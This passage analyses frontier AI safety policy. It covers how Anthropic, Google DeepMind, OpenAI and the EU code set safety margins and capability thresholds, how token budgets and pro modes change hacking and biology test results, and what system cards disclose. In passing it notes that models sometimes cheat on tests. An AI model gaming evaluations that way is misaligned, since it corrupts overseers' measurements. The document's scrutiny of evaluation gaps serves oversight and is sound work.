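Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. The last of these revisions, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer uses a multiple of effective compute as a safety margin or as a reason to test again, in either the main text or the two appendices. The 6x and 4x figures appear only in the log of past changes. The remaining numbers define the threshold at which Anthropic will consider AI research automated. The threshold is met if models could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. As an example of doubling, the policy describes a year in which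 effective compute grows 81-fold instead of 9-fold.

Some of the new rules partly serve as a safety margin. The doubling test counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen, which gives a little warning. The company also writes that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger lighter protections, but it has not set any.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For models it uses only internally, it allows itself 30 days after it recognises a significant increase in certain risks. New models trigger these rules, so they don't clearly require an extra analysis if someone builds a much better scaffold for a model already on sale, or if a price cut makes billion-token runs affordable. The next Risk Report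 would cover the change, up to six months later. Each report can describe the company's position as of 30 days before publication, so the public evidence could be seven months old just before the next report appears.

A company can also change the size of its margin by redefining the threshold. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Since version 3.3, it has been a model that could replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic said the new definition follows the actual threat more closely, which may be true. The new threshold also looks higher, and if it is, existing models are now further from it even though their capabilities have not changed.

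According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, frameworks like the original policy have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Dropping the 6x figure is easier to defend than that history suggests. Anthropic had never managed to measure the buffer properly, so outsiders could not have checked it either. Losing a fixed point at which the company must act is more serious, because a reader who finds a Risk Report unconvincing can no longer point to a number that Anthropic has missed.

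### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a forum post, describes this as a safety buffer of at least 6x. Google DeepMind promised only that its tests would give an "adequate" buffer, and the 6x was the interval between tests. The post's reading is still a fair inference, because a buffer smaller than that interval would not be adequate.

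Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes an alert threshold for each of the company's capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert is meant to go off if the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up enough to make this buffer inadequate, the company can test more often or move the alert threshold. It lists inference compute among the things it tries to match when it estimates what people will build with the model.

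The size of the alert margin depends on when the next assessment happens, and the description of testing in version 3.1 doesn't specify an interval in months. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, and assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. A released model that the company doesn't update may have no further assessment scheduled, even while outsiders improve the software around it. Its alert threshold would then have to allow for years of improvement, or the company would have to rely on what it learns from monitoring use.

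The company makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than its own staff do, so it can use its internal progress as evidence and has much less need to allow for outside effort. Its staff may still find better methods after the test.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the update as an improvement. It particularly welcomes the new Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds that trigger proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. It criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This matters for safety margins because, when an alert goes off, the company may conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and raise the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the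 test was too sensitive, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was.

OpenAI's first framework, a draft of December 2023, set a shorter interval than either, calling for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* relies on indicator thresholds, which are scores on mostly automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. Crossing one leads to a closer investigation and a decision by an internal advisory group. OpenAI doesn't say how far below the dangerous level these thresholds should be.

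OpenAI puts more of its caution into the measurement itself, by trying to match the high end of what attackers could get out of the model. A tester who has used the best scaffold and the largest plausible budget needs less margin for under-elicitation. But this approach doesn't account for future scaffolds or falling token prices.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's industry-wide guidance, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* from July 2025, includes the idea of a safety margin. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

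Companies that sign the chapter agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people get round. Signatories can also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. For example, a company whose past tests typically missed a third of what users later achieved would do better to base its margin on that figure than to guess.

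Signatories to the code agree to elicit models' capabilities at a state-of-the-art level, for example by adapting the test-time compute, tools and scaffold and by fine-tuning the model. Their elicitation should at least match what realistic attackers could do, and should reflect the software and tools that people will use with the model. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at set trigger points during a model's life, which they may define in terms of inference compute, among other quantities.

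The code does not specify how large the margin must be. A company could comply with its wording by using a sixfold compute buffer, an alert level or a well-reasoned written argument, provided it justifies the choice in the framework it gives to the EU's AI Office. Whether the code requires more than the companies' own policies do depends on which justifications the office accepts.

### What a larger budget is worth in months

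AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between the gain from a larger token budget and an allowance of time. The arithmetic here is not AISI's. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved its estimate of the hacking horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. That is a factor of 7, or log₂(7) ≈ 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, so

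2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

A test at the smaller budget therefore understated the horizon by the equivalent of about 13 months of progress. For another model, whose horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, the same calculation gives 12 months.

At the same trend of one doubling every 4.7 months, a six-month margin covers about 1.3 doublings, or a factor of 2.4. Suppose a developer with a 10-hour threshold uses this margin and sets its alert line at about 4.1 hours. A test at 2.5 million tokens gives a horizon of 2 hours, which is below that line, so the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards. A user who runs the model with 50 million tokens then gets a 14-hour horizon, which exceeds the threshold on the first day.

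There are good reasons not to lean on this comparison too hard:

- The trend follows successive new models. The six months in Anthropic's policy measured better elicitation of existing models, which may be slower, and it was a reason to test again, not a stated width for the margin.
- The trend is steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon there doubles every 2.9 months, the gap is worth about 8 months instead of 13.
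- The 14-hour estimate may be longer than any task in AISI's suite. A true figure of 8 hours would make the gap about 9 months at the 4.7-month trend.
- The figures are for hacking. METR found that much larger budgets added little on its software tasks, and the same sum there would give a gap near zero.

Most of these corrections still leave the hacking gap longer than six months. Even so, a developer can test at 50 million tokens, where runs cost about $10 on average, and then needs a margin only for gains beyond that budget. Widening the margin to 13 months instead would treat every model as if it gained sevenfold from extra tokens, including those that gain almost nothing.

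### Wide or narrow

The main reason for a wide margin is that underestimating a model's abilities is harder to undo than overestimating them. A company can relax unnecessary safeguards in a week, but it can't recall stolen or published weights. The known errors also tend to be underestimates. METR's first scaffold for o1 showed about half the ability that a tailored one did, and Anthropic's early tests understated ability by an amount its staff called significant. Testers do sometimes overestimate a model, for example when it cheats, but a developer with a product to launch has a strong incentive to look for those cases.

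A wide margin has drawbacks, though, including for legitimate users. Filters that stop a model from helping with weapons also block some legitimate researchers, and filters against hacking block people who defend networks as well as people who attack them. Protections also take money and staff. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. A developer that switches on such measures a year early for every model uses resources that could have gone to better tests or to stronger protections for the models that need them.

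Alarms that go off too early can also weaken the rule they are meant to support. In 2024 Anthropic complained that preset tests could be too conservative relative to the actual danger, and it stopped using them. A company that considers an alarm false will look for a way to change the threshold, and after a few such changes, outsiders will find it hard to tell a correction from an excuse. The competitive argument behind version 3.0 also suggests that a wide margin is hard to maintain, because if only one company keeps one, its customers may move to a rival that keeps none.

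A developer doesn't have to turn on every safeguard when a model crosses the alert line, though much of this disagreement assumes it does. It could set a wider margin for less burdensome measures. In the invented example, it might repeat the test with 20 times the tokens and put controls on its heaviest users at a horizon of 2 hours, then wait until 5 hours to turn on the filters that inconvenience everyone. Google DeepMind's lower thresholds are a step in this direction. A developer that plans to publish the weights can't stage its safeguards this way and has to settle the whole question before release.

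## Reporting the budget and testing again after release

Readers can't judge whether a safety margin is wide enough without knowing how hard the testers tried. A score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks doesn't show whether the model stopped making progress in its failed runs or ran out of tokens.

AISI wrote in March 2026 that evaluators could help readers by publishing their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Some organisations already did, but not consistently. Readers also need the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the number of attempts, the feedback it received and the scaffold, because each can change the score as much as the budget does.

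### A model entry

The table compares an invented entry with a real one, the account of AISI's hacking tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026).

| Detail | Model entry (invented) | OpenAI's account of AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Launch version, plus a copy that refuses less | A "representative" launch checkpoint, plus one with reduced refusals |
| Reasoning setting | Highest on sale | Not given |
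| Token limit per attempt | 50 million | 50 million for short tasks, 100 million for long attacks |
| Turn, time and cost limits | No turn or cost limit; 24 hours; average run cost $10 | Not given |
| Attempts | 10 at each of 71 tasks | Up to 5 per short task, 10 at one long attack |
| Feedback | The model learns at once whether a solution is right | Not given |
| Scaffold | Command line and Python; summarises its history when the context window is 90% full | Not given |
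| How failed runs ended | 70% ran out of tokens, 30% gave up | Not given |
| Gain from the last doubling of tokens | 4 points | Still rising; no figure |
| Result | 45% of attempts; 62% of tasks at least once | Expert-level tasks: 66.7% on one attempt, 90.5% within five. Long attack: 1 of 10 |

OpenAI's account gives the token limits and reports that scores were still rising when runs reached them, so readers know the results are lower bounds. It doesn't give the number of expert-level tasks, though the percentages and error margins fit 19 solved out of 21. The number of attempts also matters for the long attack, The Last Ones, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

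The rows on how failed runs ended and on the last doubling of the token budget are the most useful for telling a weak model from a test that allowed too few tokens, because they show whether more tokens would probably have helped.

Small mistakes in these details can mislead readers. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the stated budget for one test from 1 million tokens to unlimited. Readers of the first version would reasonably have expected a longer run to score higher.

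### AISI's five points

AISI's July briefing, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates to 3 July, ends with five points about its own work. They are sometimes described as commitments, but AISI worded them as current practice and work in progress, with no deadlines. According to AISI, it:

1. tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks;
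2. reports reliability (how consistently a model succeeds) and reach (the hardest tasks it can solve) against budget, so that readers can tell a weak model from an under-resourced test;
3. is working to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a result can't be trusted;
4. is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs;
5. is sharing the work with international partners to encourage better testing and reporting.

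The GPT-5.5 tests in April already used very large budgets. A minimum informative budget would make reports much easier to read, since a tester could report that a run had three times the minimum, or a third of it. But newer models can benefit from larger budgets, so AISI would have to recalculate the minimum for each model and set of tasks.

### Which version did the testers have?

o1 was the first prominent case of a report that left this unclear. METR had tested an earlier checkpoint instead of the released o1 or o1 pro, and OpenAI's own figures often showed o1 doing worse than o1-preview, apparently because they too came from an earlier version. On 11 December 2024, Zvi asked the company which parts of the system card applied to the full o1 or to o1 pro. Two days later he had no substantive reply.

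OpenAI soon became more precise about which versions of a model had been tested. Its *o3-mini System Card* names two checkpoints and attributes the red-teaming conclusions and two persuasion results to the near-final one, and all other results to the launched model. For o3, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

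Outside testers may still finish testing before the final version exists. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the system card. Because the released model differed slightly, SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on it and report any differences.

### "Pro" and "Deep Think" modes

Several companies sell a mode that uses more compute on each question, often by following several lines of reasoning in parallel. Developers have treated these modes differently:

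| Mode | Date | Safety tests of its own |
|---|---|---|
| o1 pro | December 2024 | None in the system card |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | None; OpenAI referred readers to o3's card |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Full tests |
| GPT-5 pro mode | August 2025 | Biology only |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | None published |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | February 2026 | None published at release |
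| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | February 2026 | Full tests |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None published |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Some biology and hacking tests |

OpenAI did not test o3-pro, on the grounds that it used the same underlying model as o3. Yet according to InfoQ (2025), OpenAI reported that o3-pro beat o3 and o1-pro when a model had to answer the same question correctly four times in a row. The extra compute made the same model more reliable.

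*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, criticised the lack of safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro. They first presented this as a recent problem, then corrected themselves when a reader pointed out that it went back at least to o3-pro. A commenter suggested that OpenAI probably reasoned that if the base model is safe to release, it should be safe with any scaffold an outsider could build around it, and that a pro mode is just another scaffold.

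That reasoning holds if the testers made enough attempts. Suppose a pro mode follows n lines of reasoning and picks one answer. Its answer can be right only if at least one of the n lines is right, so a best-of-n test of the base model, marked with an answer key, gives an upper limit on the pro mode's score. OpenAI's hacking challenges for GPT-5.5 come close to this, with 16 attempts at each and a best-of-12 score. The limit doesn't hold if the mode combines partial results from different lines, and a test that scores single attempts doesn't give such a limit.

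When o3-pro came out, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought a company that skips a full assessment should say so and explain why. Zvi wanted to see o3-pro on the same charts as the other models.

OpenAI did explain its choice for GPT-5. It called the base model's results "strong proxies" for the pro mode and didn't repeat most tests. It made an exception for biology, because the base model was near the threshold there and parallel compute could raise some scores. This rule is sensible, since a gain of a few points matters most just below a threshold.

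OpenAI kept the same approach for GPT-5.5 Pro, and the results allow a partial check on the proxy argument. In a biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 8.29 points higher. Both gains were well below OpenAI's 30-point threshold for further investigation. In a test of recognising which proteins would bind to a target, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and Pro scored 0%. OpenAI did not run Pro on its hacking challenges because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale.

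The proxy failed narrowly on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%, one question above the baseline on a 60-question test. This didn't affect the release, because OpenAI was already applying its High safeguards for biology. For a model without those safeguards, Pro's score would have been a reason to look closer, and a report on the base model alone would have omitted it.

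Google DeepMind tested its first Deep Think mode in full, citing "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025). Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro. It also reached the early alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google added protections before deciding whether it had reached the critical level. Deep Think had extra reinforcement learning as well as more compute, so these results don't show how much compute alone contributed.

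In February 2026 Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, another of Zvi's posts, Google had to correct its first statement, then said that its framework didn't strictly require tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would share them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, which covers ordinary benchmarks, does give the number of attempts behind each score, normally one.

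Later that month, Google focused its safety tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Deep Think did considerably worse at hacking than the normal mode once testers allowed for its cost, and showed no higher ability even with a lot of inference. Testing only the highest setting can also understate what a model can do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" effort to "high".

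### System cards in 2026

None of the three companies consistently publishes everything in the model entry. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives no token, time or cost limit for its safety tests and refers readers to an earlier report for more detail. The card's phrase "high levels of inference" could mean ten or a thousand times the normal compute.

OpenAI used a similar phrase for GPT-5.5. To rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's highest hacking threshold, the company ran searches for vulnerabilities over several days with "high test-time-compute" settings, but it didn't say how much compute that was. A large budget mattered most in this test because OpenAI was using the model's failure to argue that it lacked an ability.

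OpenAI gave more detail in September in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card includes a curve of success against output tokens for ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI set no time limit but capped the tokens, though its description of the test doesn't give the cap. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, it reported single-attempt and best-of-four scores, and counted the tokens used in all four attempts. It also plotted how often the model resisted jailbreaks against the number of attempts the attacker made. OpenAI repeated its warning from the o1 card that the results are only a lower bound.

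The Astra card also shows how much test conditions can matter. Irregular tested the model without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts ran it in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, at the "Ultra" setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the task). In that setup, Astra broke into the current version of a hardened browser and gained control of a hardened operating system. The browser attack took 29 hours against a build that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours against the official release.

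A reader who saw only Irregular's result might have placed Astra below OpenAI's highest threshold, which depends partly on a model's ability to attack hardened systems. The two teams attacked different targets, and OpenAI gives no budget for Irregular's tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between their results came from compute. OpenAI also omits the tokens, cost and number of attempts for its own runs, so readers can't work out the cost per success.

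Anthropic reports results at more than one budget for at least some tests. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* describes exploit results from Anthropic's July card in which Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour budget but fell behind at six hours. A report with only the two-hour figure would have made the models look about equally dangerous. But budgets in hours are harder to compare across setups than budgets in tokens, because a faster computer does more work in the same time.

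### When to test again

Even a thorough report goes out of date. Four changes after release should lead to a new test:

- The developer offers a mode that uses more compute than the tested one.
- The developer or an outsider builds a much better scaffold, or gives the model a powerful new tool.
- The price falls far enough that attackers can afford more tokens than the testers used.
- Someone outside the company shows that the model can do more than the report claims.

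A published token limit helps set the date for the price trigger. If testers allowed 20 times as many tokens as the attackers of concern could afford on release day, and prices fall tenfold a year, those attackers will be able to afford the full limit about 16 months after release.

Developers have adopted parts of this list. OpenAI decides case by case whether the extra compute in a pro mode could change the risk, and tests the mode separately if so. Google DeepMind tests at a fixed interval and when it detects a significant jump in capability, but a higher-compute mode doesn't automatically count as one, as the Gemini 3 upgrade shows. Anthropic once tested again after six months' worth of better elicitation, but now ties its extra analyses to new models. In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice can set their own trigger points, including ones based on inference compute.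 None of these rules lists a fall in the price of inference as a reason to test again.

At least one developer has updated a system card to cover new software around an existing model. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also invited outside researchers to look, after release, for a single jailbreak that would defeat the model's biology safeguards. That programme can reveal a failed safeguard, but it isn't designed to find abilities that pre-release tests missed.

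There is no clean public case in which a developer tested a model before release and the model later did better on the same test with more compute. Outside scaffolds improved o1-preview's coding, which comes close, but METR's tester gave no figures for the gains.

GPT-5.2 Pro is the closest case with a measured score. Mahajan and the co-author accidentally ran it instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and it did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 at around 78%, although Opus had tools and GPT-5.2 Pro did not. But OpenAI had published no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro, so there was no earlier finding to exceed, and being able to read figures is far from being able to make a weapon. Mahajan and the co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk,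 largely because of OpenAI's filters.

The lack of a clear case in which the tests were wrong is weak evidence that they were right, because few people could find one. Many of the important test sets are private, and running them at high compute is expensive. An accidental run by Mahajan and a co-author cost $6,000 for one benchmark. They proposed that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation test new models quickly after release, and named cost as the main obstacle.
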